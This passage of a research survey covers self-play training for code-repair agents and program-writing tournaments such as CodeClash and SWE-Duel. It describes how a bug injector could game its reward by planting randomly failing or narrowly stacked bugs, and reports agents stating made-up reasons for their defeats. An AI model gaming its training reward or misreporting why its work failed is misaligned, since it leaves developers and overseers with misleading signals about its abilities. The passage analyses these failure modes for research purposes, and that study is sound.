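The injector could make the solver's success a matter of chance. For example, it could add a fault that makes the program fail at random about three-quarters of the time, and write the code so obscurely that the solver can neither find nor remove the fault. About a quarter of attempts would then pass no matter how good the solver is, and the best it could do is leave the code alone. Requiring tests to give the same result every time would rule out the simplest versions of this strategy, but Wei and colleagues doubt that any such rule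 could rule out all of them. An injector that can write arbitrary programs has too many ways to make results unpredictable to the solver.

The usual signs of saturation would not reveal this failure, because few groups would have the same reward for every attempt. GRPO would reinforce attempts that passed by luck just as it reinforces better ones, but these updates would tend to cancel out over many bugs, leaving the solver no more skilled.

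The injector could also set valid problems that are all hard in the same narrow way, such as longer and longer arithmetic. In software, it could combine several separate bugs into one task and require the solver to repair them all. Suppose the solver can repair each bug 80% of the time. It would then repair all six bugs in a task 0.8^6, or 26%, of the time. If practice raises the success rate for a single bug to 90%, the injector can use 13 bugs and bring the solve rate back to 25%. The solver would get a little better at one type of repair without having to learn any others.

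Wei and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision strategy and think it could arise in Absolute Zero too. It requires much less freedom than making tests fail at random, because changing the length or number of problems is enough.

These arguments are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues do not report either strategy in their experiments. They also note that an injector unaware of its situation might never devise the random-failure strategy, even if it were superintelligent. The narrower strategy seems more likely to emerge from ordinary training because it needs no plan. Reinforcement learning could strengthen a habit that happens to keep the solve rate near its target.

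### Limiting the injector

Wei and colleagues recommend stopping SSR before the injector finds its best strategies, whereas in chess, self-play works better the more fully it explores the game. They would keep the injector's behaviour close to its original instructions, while still letting it learn to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty.

Wei and colleagues also recommend drawing tasks from a large and varied collection of real code, so that variety does not depend on the reward. An unsuccessful experiment supports this advice. They trained SSR on only 23 repositories from the two benchmarks, using versions older than any of the benchmark tasks. The model did no better than one trained on a larger number of other repositories, even though familiarity with the benchmark projects should have helped. They think 23 projects offered too little variety.

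The third recommendation is to use self-play to improve a model's ordinary language only if the training also includes current human language. Two copies of a model can communicate efficiently in ways people would not understand, and can learn behaviour that works only with each other. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. In theory, the second player does best to accept any positive offer, but real people often refuse unfair ones. Self-play would not teach a model to expect this. SSR largely avoids the problem by describing bugs through tests, but this gives the model no practice in understanding vague requests.

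The ablation suggests another safeguard, which is to reward the injector only for valid bugs. The injector then gains nothing by keeping the solve rate at 26%, and in the experiment this simpler reward performed almost as well. In a longer run, however, the injector might settle on whichever valid bug is easiest to make. A difficulty reward would discourage that if the bugs became too easy to fix.

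Wei and colleagues could not find out how SSR behaves in much longer runs, because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They suspect several causes, including poor settings, the length of the attempts and self-play itself. Their results therefore come from the limited self-play that they favour in their own analysis. They present SSR as a first step toward superintelligent software agents. That goal would need far more training, and their analysis gives reasons to expect the injector's tasks to become less useful as the injector gets better at earning its reward. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes a related problem, in which bugs become less realistic when unit tests alone determine the reward.

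## Later trials of bug self-play: tasks that teach nothing and bugs that look unreal

Two other groups tried bug self-play in 2026, with smaller budgets than Self-play SWE-RL had, and each ran into a different problem. In one trial, the solver could learn nothing from most of the planted bugs. In the other, the bugs became less and less like the mistakes in real code.

### Most planted bugs gave no signal

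Before designing their own method, Liang, Huang and colleagues (*SWE-growth*, 2026) measured how many planted bugs would be useful for training. Their solver, which they call the student, was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. It tried to fix each bug four times. The bugs were in projects written in Go, Python, TypeScript and JavaScript.

| Result of the four attempts | Groups | Share |
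|---|---|---|
| All failed | 47 | 74.6% |
| All passed | 3 | 4.8% |
| Some passed and some failed | 13 | 20.6% |

In total, 50 of the 63 groups (79.4%) were silent. The 13 mixed groups also came from only a few of the original issues.

Most of these bugs were too hard for the student. If every bug had a solve rate of 26%, the rate favoured by the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, only about 30% of groups of four attempts would give no training signal.

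The 79.4% comes from a small sample. In a separate measurement on bugs made from 101 source issues, 50.6% of groups of four were silent. Doubling the attempts to eight lowered this only to 44.7%, which suggests that the student's repairs of many bugs either almost always succeeded or almost always failed.

### Adding a teacher

A stronger model may still be able to repair a bug that the student failed to repair in all four attempts. Liang and colleagues gave the 47 such bugs to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a stronger model whose weights stay frozen. This teacher repaired 17 of them at least once in four attempts, and 9 at least twice.

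SWE-growth uses the teacher's results to decide what to do with each bug:

1. The injector, a separate model that starts from the same weights as the student, plants a bug in a working repository. The bug must make certain tests fail without breaking the others.
2. The student makes four attempts. If any of them fail, the teacher also makes four, under the same limits.
3. If the student fails every time and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the bug is used for imitation. The student trains on the commands from the teacher's successful attempts.
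4. After the imitation training, the student tries the selected bugs again. If it now has a mixture of passes and failures, and still succeeds less often than the teacher, the bug is used for GRPO.
5. The injector earns 1 for a valid bug that enters either kind of training and 0 for a valid bug that enters neither. Invalid bugs can cost it up to 1.

Imitation comes first because GRPO needs some successes to work with, and the teacher's repairs show the student how to achieve them.

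In an early trial, the student trained for 12 steps on the teacher's repairs and then retried five bugs it had always failed to fix. It now fixed three of them on some attempts but not others. This is only weak evidence that the imitation worked, because a student with a 10% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt still fails four times in a row about 66% of the time. Some of the bugs might have given the same mixed results when retried without any training.

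Step 4 also rejects some bugs that GRPO could have used. In React Redux, a JavaScript library, the untrained injector planted a bug that the student repaired in two of four attempts and the teacher in one, so SWE-growth would not train on it. After training, the injector planted a different bug in the same library. The student again repaired it twice, but the teacher repaired it every time.

Training the injector made its bugs easier overall. The share of bugs repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0% for the student and from 39.1% to 60.0% for the teacher. This fits the reward, since the injector gets nothing for a bug that the teacher cannot repair. In Self-play SWE-RL, by contrast, the injector's reward is highest when the solver rarely succeeds.

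### What the teacher added

The table gives scores after two rounds of training on 101 source issues. TerminalBench 2.1 tests whether an agent can complete varied tasks through a command line, and none of its tasks appeared in training. The spreads are standard deviations over three evaluations of the same model.

| Model or method | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.7% ± 1.3 | 11.0% ± 1.7 |
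| Student-only self-play | 29.1% ± 1.3 | 13.1% ± 2.1 |
| Self-play plus teacher | 29.9% ± 1.4 | 14.7% ± 1.9 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% ± 1.1 | 17.2% ± 2.2 |
| Teacher | 38.5% ± 1.9 | 42.1% ± 2.4 |

In the "self-play plus teacher" baseline, the student also imitates the teacher's repairs, but GRPO uses every mixed group and the injector keeps its original reward. SWE-growth's lead of 1.8 points over this baseline on SWE-Bench Pro therefore reflects how it chooses tasks and rewards the injector. Liang and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant across the three evaluations. That test doesn't cover differences between training runs, which could matter because the training was brief, with 36 examples for imitation and nine groups for GRPO in the first round.

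The self-play baselines are Liang and colleagues' own, much smaller versions of Self-play SWE-RL. SWE-growth and the baseline with a teacher each generated about 100 million tokens over the whole experiment, compared with about 2.5 billion in Wei and colleagues' run. The student-only version gained 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, little more than the spread between evaluations. This result is some evidence about self-play on a small budget, but only weak evidence about how well the original system could do.

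A student trained to imitate the teacher's solutions to 6,805 tasks did nearly as well as SWE-growth on SWE-Bench Pro, reaching 30.8%, but its TerminalBench score fell to 9.8%. SWE-growth improved on both benchmarks and needed far fewer source issues.

Requiring the teacher to be ahead of the student on GRPO tasks made a small difference. When Liang and colleagues repeated the second round with all the mixed groups, the student scored 31.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 31.7% for the full method. It scored 30.5% with randomly chosen mixed groups, equal in number to those the full method used. These gaps are within the usual spread, but the full method also scored higher in the first round and on TerminalBench.

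SWE-growth is only partly self-improvement, because the teacher was already better than the trained student. The student also began by imitating successful attempts from Kimi K3, another outside model. Without this imitation step, SWE-growth finished at 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro and 15.8% on TerminalBench.

A developer training the best available model would have no stronger teacher, so Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker one, Qwen3.5-9B. It solved 192 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 199 for the untrained student. On 688 tasks that all the models completed, the student went from 195 solved to 208 after one round with this teacher. The gain of 13 tasks could be partly luck, but a weaker model could plausibly help with the bugs it repairs more reliably than the student does. The strongest teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not produce the best student. It scored 51.2% itself, but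 its student reached only 31.1%.

### Bugs that fail tests but look unreal

A unit test can show that a program is broken, but not whether anyone would plausibly have broken it that way. *BugSourceBench*, a benchmark introduced in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, measures how much this matters. Its 127 test tasks each ask for a short Python function, and each task comes with four different faulty programs:

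- a correct solution into which a person has put a mistake
- a model's faulty solution that a person has edited, leaving it faulty
- a failed attempt by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B
- a failed attempt by gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model.

The instructions and tests are the same for all four, so any difference in repair rates comes from the bugs. One task asks for a chart based on the sum of each row in a table. The human-edited program plots the wrong statistic, while both models' programs add up the columns instead of the rows.

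The Stanford researchers who built the benchmark trained a 7-billion-parameter model to insert and repair bugs. Their generator could make any edit to a correct function, whereas the injector in Self-play SWE-RL removes code or reverses past changes. The generator's reward was 1 if some of the four repair attempts passed and others failed, -0.2 if all four had the same result, and -1 if the bug was invalid.

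During this self-play, the generator's bugs became harder for an earlier version of the fixer, and the fixer got better at repairing bugs from an earlier version of the generator. On BugSourceBench, however, repair rates rose at first and later fell, especially for the two kinds of bug that people had worked on. The fixer was adapting to bugs that rarely occur outside training.

Using separate models for the two roles did no better, so sharing weights does not seem to be the cause. In that comparison, standard self-play repaired 31.7% of the human-written bugs, about half its rate in the main results. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on the training run or on when training stops.

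### Anchoring the bugs to examples

Anchored Self-Play adds a reference set of 900 bugs from the same four sources, all taken from training tasks, and uses the set to influence both roles.

For the generator, it adds a reward for resemblance. A separate model converts each code change into a list of numbers, with similar changes getting similar lists. The method compares a new bug with the five closest reference bugs and adjusts the reward:

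generator reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity)

The adjustment stays within fixed limits, so resemblance can tip the balance between two suitable bugs without outweighing the need for a valid one.

The method sometimes gives the fixer a reference bug instead of a generated one, so the fixer regularly practices on the target kinds of mistake even if the generator drifts away from them.

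| Source of the bug | Before training | Standard self-play | Anchored Self-Play | Gain over self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 1.3 points |
| Human-edited | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% | 5.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% | 12.6 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% | 8.7 points |
| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 7.0 points |

About three-quarters of the gain comes from bugs written by models. On human-written bugs, the difference is about two tasks out of 127, too small to mean much. Standard self-play also beat the untrained model on these bugs, because the researchers tested the version of each model that scored best on separate validation tasks. The later decline therefore doesn't appear in the table.

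Results on human-written bugs were better with a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Standard self-play barely changed its score, from 51.6% before training to 50.8% after, while Anchored Self-Play raised it to 58.3%.

Mixing reference bugs into the fixer's training raised the average by 0.4 points over standard self-play, and the resemblance reward alone raised it by 1.8. Using both raised it by 7.0. This may be because the fixer needs many bugs of a given kind to improve, and a generator steered toward the reference set can supply them.

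The benefit was smaller on bugs from other sources. On DebugBench, a collection of faulty solutions to programming puzzles, Anchored Self-Play repaired 60.3% of bugs and standard self-play 58.7%. Some of the gain on BugSourceBench probably comes from using reference bugs drawn from the same four sources as the test bugs. But as few as 50 reference bugs helped, so a developer who knows what kind of bugs to expect could collect enough examples with little effort.

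### How much does realism matter?

A human-written bug isn't necessarily realistic. The bugs that people wrote for BugSourceBench were deliberate, whereas the two models made their mistakes while trying to solve the task.

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference affects training. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 either to plant bugs in a repository or to add a new feature, and kept the features that accidentally broke existing tests. The range of accidental bugs was closer to that of real bugs. The deliberate bugs were concentrated in a few types, such as code that loses track of a program's state.

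They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate successful repairs. After training on other bugs, it scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding 1,200 repairs of deliberate bugs left the score unchanged, while adding the same number of repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%.

Realism may not explain the whole difference. Training on repairs of bugs made by undoing real programmers' changes raised the score only to 50.7%, although those bugs should be at least as realistic. The accidental bugs were also harder, since Claude repaired 41.4% of them, compared with 63.5% of the bugs made by undoing changes. They were also much larger than the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, adding an average of 416 lines rather than about six. Training a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate repairs of the accidental bugs slightly lowered its score.

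Asking programmers is a more direct way to measure realism. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plant bugs by showing it 13,407 real repairs in reverse. Three software engineers then compared its bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and chose which they would be more likely to see at work. They chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% when the model first described the bug in words. Bugs from models simply told to alter some code were chosen much less often.

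A score above 50% may only mean that the generated bugs are more typical than real ones, since real projects also contain strange mistakes that an engineer would not expect. The study measured how hard the bugs were for coding agents but did not train an agent on them, so it can't show whether looking realistic makes a bug more useful for training.

### Rewarding bugs that help with trusted tasks

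*Socratic-SWE* tries to measure usefulness directly. A separate model reads the logs of the solver's past attempts and writes short guides to its recurring mistakes. The bug generator uses these guides to plan new bugs. In a guide for OAuthLib, a Python library for handling logins, the model writes that the solver confuses several values that are all stored as text, and suggests planting bugs that swap them.

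The generator's reward depends on 100 trusted repair tasks that are never used for training:

generator reward = validity × similarity between the new bug's update and the trusted tasks' average update

Validity is 1 or 0. An update is the change that reinforcement learning would make to the solver's weights. The similarity between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. A silent group produces no update, so it gets no reward. A bug that the solver repairs only by luck should also get little reward on average, even if its solve rate looks ideal. This makes the reward harder to exploit in the ways that worried Wei and colleagues.

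After three rounds, a 9-billion-parameter model had improved from 42.6% to 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 17.2% to 22.9% on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers' version of Self-play SWE-RL reached 47.0% and 20.7%. Replacing the generator's reward with ones based only on difficulty lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 1.6 to 3.0 points. That drop is better evidence for the reward than the comparison with Self-play SWE-RL, because Socratic-SWE also trains its solver differently, with partial credit for incomplete repairs.

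### What comes from outside the loop

All three remedies add something that self-play did not produce. SWE-growth uses a teacher, Anchored Self-Play uses example bugs, and Socratic-SWE uses trusted tasks. Their gains cannot be compared directly because the models, benchmarks and versions of self-play differ.

The teacher contributes the most, since it shows the student how to repair bugs the student can't yet fix. But it becomes less useful as the student catches up, because SWE-growth trains only on bugs where the teacher does better. A student that outperformed its teacher on every kind of bug would have nothing left to train on.

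Example bugs keep the generator close to a chosen kind of mistake however good the fixer becomes, but they don't show whether the fixer can still learn from a new bug. They can also steer training toward the wrong kind of bug. With only human-written and human-edited references, Anchored Self-Play repaired 67.5% of human-written bugs but only about 11% of those written by gpt-oss-20b.

Trusted tasks measure what the solver learns from a bug, at least for work that resembles those tasks. But they are a fixed set and can saturate like any other. If the solver mastered all 100, the generator would have no direction to follow until someone supplied harder ones.

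The supply of code also limits these methods. Socratic-SWE had almost stopped improving by its fifth round, when it scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Its developers attribute the slowdown to a fixed pool of repositories. SWE-growth levelled off at 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro with 101 source issues and at 33.3% with 1,000. Its best TerminalBench score fell from 17.5% to 16.1% with the larger pool, so more bugs of the same general kind did not make the agent better at other work.

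## CodeClash: programs that compete in tournaments

A match between two programs shows which one did better, so it needs no planted bugs, reference solutions or unit tests. CodeClash tests language models with such matches. The models write programs that play the games, and between rounds they can study the results and revise their code. Yang and colleagues did not train any model on the outcomes, so their experiments measure how well existing models use competitive feedback, not whether training on it would improve them.

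### One tournament from start to finish

BattleSnake, one of the six arenas in the study, resembles the video game Snake. Two programs each steer a snake around an 11-by-11 grid. On every turn, each snake moves one cell and loses a point of health. Food restores a snake's health and makes it longer. A snake dies if it runs into a wall, its own body or the other snake's body. If the two heads collide, the shorter snake dies, or both die if they are the same length. The last snake alive wins.

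A tournament has 15 rounds. Both models start with the same folder, which contains the rules, the game software and a simple snake program that already works. Each round then goes as follows:

1. In the edit phase, each model has up to 30 turns to work on its own copy of the folder, with one command per turn. It can read the rules, analyse past games, play test games or rewrite the snake. It cannot see its opponent's code.
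2. CodeClash checks that both programs run. If only one does, that program wins the round.
3. The programs play 1,000 games, and the one with more wins takes the round.
4. CodeClash copies the game logs into both folders. For every turn of a game, the log gives the position, length and health of each snake and the location of the food.

A model keeps no memory from one edit phase to the next. It starts each phase with only the files in its folder, so information from earlier phases is available only if the model saved it there, in the code or in notes.

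Suppose a snake keeps trapping itself in corners. The model could write a script to find this pattern in the final turns of the lost games. It could then make the snake avoid small enclosed spaces, play the new version against the old one, and leave a note explaining the change. The model has all the logs and game software it needs to do this.

The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. If they are level, the winner is the model that won a round most recently.

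Playing 1,000 games per round removes most of the luck. A program with a 52% chance of winning each game would win a majority of them about 89% of the time, ignoring draws.

### Elo ratings

The main study tested eight models. Every pair played ten tournaments in each arena, which makes 28 × 6 × 10 = 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Yang and colleagues summarise the results with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

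expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall rating of 1389 and Claude Sonnet 4 has 1223. The difference is 166 points, so the expected win rate for Sonnet 4.5 is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.415)), or 72%. Yang and colleagues report that it won 71% of the tournaments between the two. The formula is less accurate for some other pairs. It predicts that Sonnet 4.5 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 82% of the time, but it won 73%.

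| Model | Overall | RobotRumble | RoboCode | Poker | Halite | Core War | BattleSnake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1423 | 1361 | 1248 | 1408 | 1641 | 1470 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1293 | 1409 | 1599 | 1522 | 1199 | 1339 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1309 | 1338 | 1277 | 1576 | 1348 | 1357 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1361 | 1033 | 1233 | 1111 | 1339 | 1253 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1092 | 1217 | 1429 | 1185 | 926 | 1369 |
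| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1044 | 1315 | 978 | 1186 | 1043 | 1115 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1016 | 1033 | 886 | 824 | 1170 | 833 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 1057 | 890 | 945 | 784 | 929 | 860 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 led in three arenas, GPT-5 in two and o3 in one. By the formula, Sonnet 4.5 should beat GPT-5 in 93% of Core War tournaments but only 12% of poker tournaments, so the overall ranking depends a good deal on which arenas the benchmark includes. Sonnet 4.5's overall lead of 29 points over GPT-5 is also small relative to the standard error of about 18 points on each rating. The two models split their direct tournaments evenly.

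The ratings measure each model only relative to the others. Yang and colleagues fix the average at 1200, so if every model improved equally at writing programs, the ratings would stay the same.

### Did the agents use the feedback?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of rounds right after a loss. The win rate for o3 was 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models cannot reconsider a failing strategy.

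I think these comeback rates are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that has just lost a round is more likely to be facing a strong opponent.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of winning each round in three-quarters of its tournaments and a 10% chance in the rest, and that these chances never change during a tournament. It would win 70% of its rounds overall, 30% of those after a loss and 10% of those after five straight losses, which is close to Sonnet 4.5's record. The comeback rates therefore suggest that a model's chance of beating its opponent seldom changes during a tournament, but they cannot show whether both programs stayed the same or both improved.

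The agents' behaviour in the edit phase is better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer questions about the records of these phases. Three of the researchers also judged 100 of the records, and their majority view matched GPT-5's answer in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question.

The two Claude Sonnet models had usually seen evidence, such as a log or a test result, that could justify their changes. Every other model made changes without such evidence in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. Many agents read only the first lines of a log or calculated their win rate in the last round, which is not enough to tell why a program lost.

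Agents also invented explanations for their defeats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a specific but unsupported reason for a defeat in more than 17% of rounds, and in 46% of rounds in BattleSnake. Typically, an agent read the opening of one game log, which did not include the deciding moment, and then stated why it had lost the game.

Few agents checked whether their changes worked. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes by playing games or running unit tests in 56% of rounds, and GPT-5 did so in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in about one round in five. These figures somewhat overstate the testing, because rounds in which an agent left its program unchanged counted as both justified and tested.

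The folders became more cluttered as well. The number of files agents created grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. One of its BattleSnake folders held 52 files by the last round, including 13 whose names began with "analyze_", most of which did the same job on different logs. Since the folder is the agent's only memory, clutter could make old lessons harder to find, but Sonnet 4.5 still came first.

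### Why more feedback was not enough

The logs record far more than the result of a round, but the agent must extract that information to improve its program. In Digital Red Queen, the language model never saw the battle results, but the search used them by keeping the programs that scored well. CodeClash has no such selection step, so a new program replaces the old one even if it is worse, unless the agent notices and reverses the change. A scaffold that automatically played each new version against the previous one would prevent some of these mistakes, though beating an earlier version does not guarantee better results against the opponent.

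An experiment with three models shows the same gap between having information and using it. Before each edit phase, every player received a copy of its opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds, but its share of rounds won fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 opened it in only 12.8% of rounds, and its share rose by 7.8 points. (The main text places this experiment in Core War, while the appendix says Halite, a game of capturing territory. Halite fits the models' ratings much better.)

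Models did not need to use feedback well to get a high rating either. Although few of o3's changes were justified or tested, it came third of eight. Its general knowledge of programming and games was probably enough to beat most of these opponents, much as GPT-4o could write strong pursuit programs for Car Tag without seeing any scores. More than 85% of the models' commands ran successfully, so command-line skill was not the main obstacle.

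All eight models date from 2025, and the leaderboard on the project website of Yang and colleagues lists no others. Results were more encouraging in LLM Skirmish, a similar contest with some newer models. Five models each wrote 25 scripts over several five-round tournaments, and all 125 scripts then played one another. Average win rates rose between the first and fifth rounds for four of the five models, by 20% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7% for GPT 5.2. Because every script faced the same set of opponents, these gains can't come simply from a rival getting worse. They suggest that newer models learn something from earlier results, although the contest differs from CodeClash and the figures are not comparable.

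### Ladders of human-written programs

In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Yang and colleagues compared models with human programmers in a single match-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played ten tournaments against gigachad, the top open-source program on the public leaderboard of RobotRumble, a game in which teams of robots fight on a grid. Sonnet 4.5 could revise its program before every round, while gigachad never changed. Sonnet 4.5 lost all 150 rounds and won none of the 37,500 games.

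A later version replaces this test with two ladders, one of 58 human-written RobotRumble programs and one of 264 Core War programs. Yang and colleagues ranked the programs in each ladder by having them all play one another. A model starts with the code of the weakest program and plays seven rounds against each opponent, keeping its code as it climbs. Its score is the rank of the highest opponent it beats in the best of five runs.

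| Model | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | RobotRumble rating | Core War ladder (of 264) | Core War rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 1423 | 205 | 1641 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 1293 | 201 | 1199 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 1092 | 260 | 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 1044 | 233 | 1043 |

The main text does not say whether rank 1 is the strongest or weakest program. The appendix says the ranking runs from weakest to strongest, and the main text calls GPT-5 mini's scores the best. On this reading, GPT-5 mini beat all but one of the RobotRumble programs and all but four of the Core War programs, which would put it close to the best human-written programs.

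Read this way, however, the ladder puts the models in almost the reverse order of their ratings, even though Yang and colleagues call the two broadly consistent. By its Core War rating, GPT-5 mini should win under 2% of tournaments against Sonnet 4.5, yet it finished 55 places higher on the ladder. If rank 1 were the strongest program, the models' order would fit the ratings well, and GPT-5 mini would have beaten only the two weakest RobotRumble programs. Playing against unchanging human programs may require different skills, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The appendix clearly states which end of the ladder is strongest, but the ladder scores are poor evidence of how close models are to human experts until someone checks them against the published list of programs.

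The rule for moving up is also unclear. In the main text, a model must win a majority of the seven rounds, including the last, but in the appendix three wins including the last are enough. Under the appendix's rule, a model could advance after losing four rounds.

Yang and colleagues still state in the abstract, including in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. Only the original test supports that statement, and it involved one model, one human-written program and one game. *But we code to achieve goals*, CodeClash's launch announcement, made the broader claim that in one arena even the worst program on the human leaderboard was far ahead of the best model. The ladder results do not support this, because all four models beat some human-written programs whichever way the ranks run.

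### Are opponents better than unit tests?

Yang and colleagues argue against the use of unit tests in systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They claim that evolving opponents never saturate, and they consider relative performance a richer training signal than correctness.

But both systems already use a graded score, and AlphaEvolve's running-time score has no known ceiling. Yang and colleagues answer that speed is a narrow goal, while an arena can reward anything from profit to survival. This is a good reason to use arenas to test a wider range of abilities, but it does not show that arenas provide a better training signal.

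CodeClash's results show that a contest can stop being informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 95% of its tournaments against Qwen3 Coder. If a trainer treated each tournament as one rollout and rewarded only the winner, about two-thirds of groups of eight would provide no training signal because every attempt would win, the same as for a coding task with a 95% solve rate. Rewarding the share of games won would often distinguish the attempts, but not against gigachad, because every version of Sonnet 4.5's program scored zero against it.

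Adding players makes the results less predictable. In Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next 18.2% of the time with two players and 48.4% with six. Some increase is inevitable, because if players were equally matched, the winner would change 50% of the time with two players and 83% with six. Even allowing for that, the six-player contests were less one-sided.

A match result is also harder to trace to a particular edit than a test result. If an agent's snake wins 400 games in one round and 550 in the next, the agent's edits may have helped, or the opponent may have made its own program worse. The agent cannot replay its new program against the opponent's old one to find out, because it has no access to that code. A trainer who controls both sides could do this, and could also keep old opponents to detect cycling. But the extra matches would add computing time, and a CodeClash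 tournament already takes 75 minutes on average, or about five minutes per round.

Yang and colleagues also see promise in the variety of programs the contests produce. They measured how similar the text of a model's BattleSnake programs was across ten tournaments against the same opponent, with identical programs scoring 1. GPT-5's average fell from 0.41 in the first round to 0.16 in the last. Varied attempts would be useful for reinforcement learning, but programs with different text may still use the same strategy. The warriors in Digital Red Queen became more alike in behaviour while their code remained different, and even pointless edits would lower the similarity score.

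Yang and colleagues suggest training models on contest records as well as in the arenas, though they acknowledge that the arenas are smaller and more self-contained than most real systems.

### CATArena and SWE-Duel

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both contests and fixed measures. The agents write programs that play gomoku, poker, chess and bridge against one another, and they also work on two tasks where the score depends on how fast their code runs. After each round, they see the results and their rivals' code. In the games, each version of a program gets an average win rate against all the versions that any agent wrote in any round, so its improvement is visible even if its rivals improve too. An agent's improvement score is the slope of a line fitted to its averages. For example, averages of 40%, 50%, 48% and 58% over four rounds give a slope of 5.2 percentage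 points per round. Fu and colleagues found that the agents with the best first programs did not necessarily improve the most, and that agents struggled to learn from their own results and their rivals' code at the same time. The slope partly measures imitation, because a weak agent can improve by copying a better program. Agents can also copy one another on the speed tasks, so even a fixed measure can come with feedback that changes as other agents improve.

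*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) held a contest on real software projects. One agent adds a feature to a project, writes tests for it and then hides a bug in the new code. The visible tests still pass, and only secret tests expose the bug. The other agent reviews the change without being told about the bug, and wins only if its revised code passes both the visible and secret tests. It cannot win by deleting the feature, because the feature's tests would fail. The tournament had 11 participants, each a model paired with a scaffold, and ran for 1,500 turns across 15 projects. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold came first and repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. Claude Opus 4.8 with the simple scaffold used in CodeClash came second, and won 27.3% of its turns as the agent hiding the bug, more than any other participant. With Anthropic's own Claude Code scaffold, the same model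 won only 7.3% of those turns and came eighth, so results can depend heavily on the scaffold.

Minn and colleagues hope that tasks will become harder as the agents that write them improve. As preliminary evidence, they report that within one family of models, a fixed reviewer failed 42.9% of tasks written by the newest version, compared with 4.0% for older versions. Before using a task, they check that the agent that wrote it can find and repair the bug in a fresh session with only the information that the reviewer will have. This excludes impossible tasks but also favours easy ones, because a bug that the agent can repair 26% of the time has a 26% chance of passing the check, while one that it can repair 95% of the time almost always passes. That is acceptable for ranking agents, but in self-play it would remove many of the difficult bugs that give GRPO a mixture of successes and failures.

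## Training on wins and losses: what has been tried

CodeClash and SWE-Duel compare already trained models. To train a model in an arena, a developer would have to turn match results into a reward. Researchers tried several parts of this in 2026, but most of the experiments either did not update the model's weights or took their reward from something other than a match.

### What a match result is worth

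A match without draws has a binary result, like a test. If a program wins with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 against an equal opponent, where p is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when the program wins 90% of the time and 0.0099 when it wins 99%. Against a fixed opponent that the program always beats, the variance is zero, the same as for a test that it always passes.

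A win rate over many matches is a finer reward than a single result, because averaging over n matches divides the variance by n. Over 1,000 matches against an equal opponent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Extra matches help less against a weak opponent, because a better program hardly wins any more often. In the Elo formula, a small rating gain raises the win rate p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 1.

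The table shows what happens when a program improves by 50 Elo points. The last column gives the number of matches that the old and new versions must each play before the expected difference in their win rates reaches two standard errors.

| Win rate before | Variance of one match | Win rate after | Matches per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 57.1% | about 390 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 92.3% | about 1,200 |
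| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.2% | about 11,300 |

An equal opponent therefore makes improvement easiest to detect, and self-play tends to provide one. But high variance can also come from luck alone. If eight identical programs each play one match against an equal opponent, there is about a 99% chance that some will win and others lose, and GRPO would then reinforce the winners even though they are no better than the losers. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which evolves game-playing programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, reduces this noise by replacing scores from a few games with larger evaluations. It also gives more weight to the opponents that are hardest to beat.

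### Imitating CodeClash players

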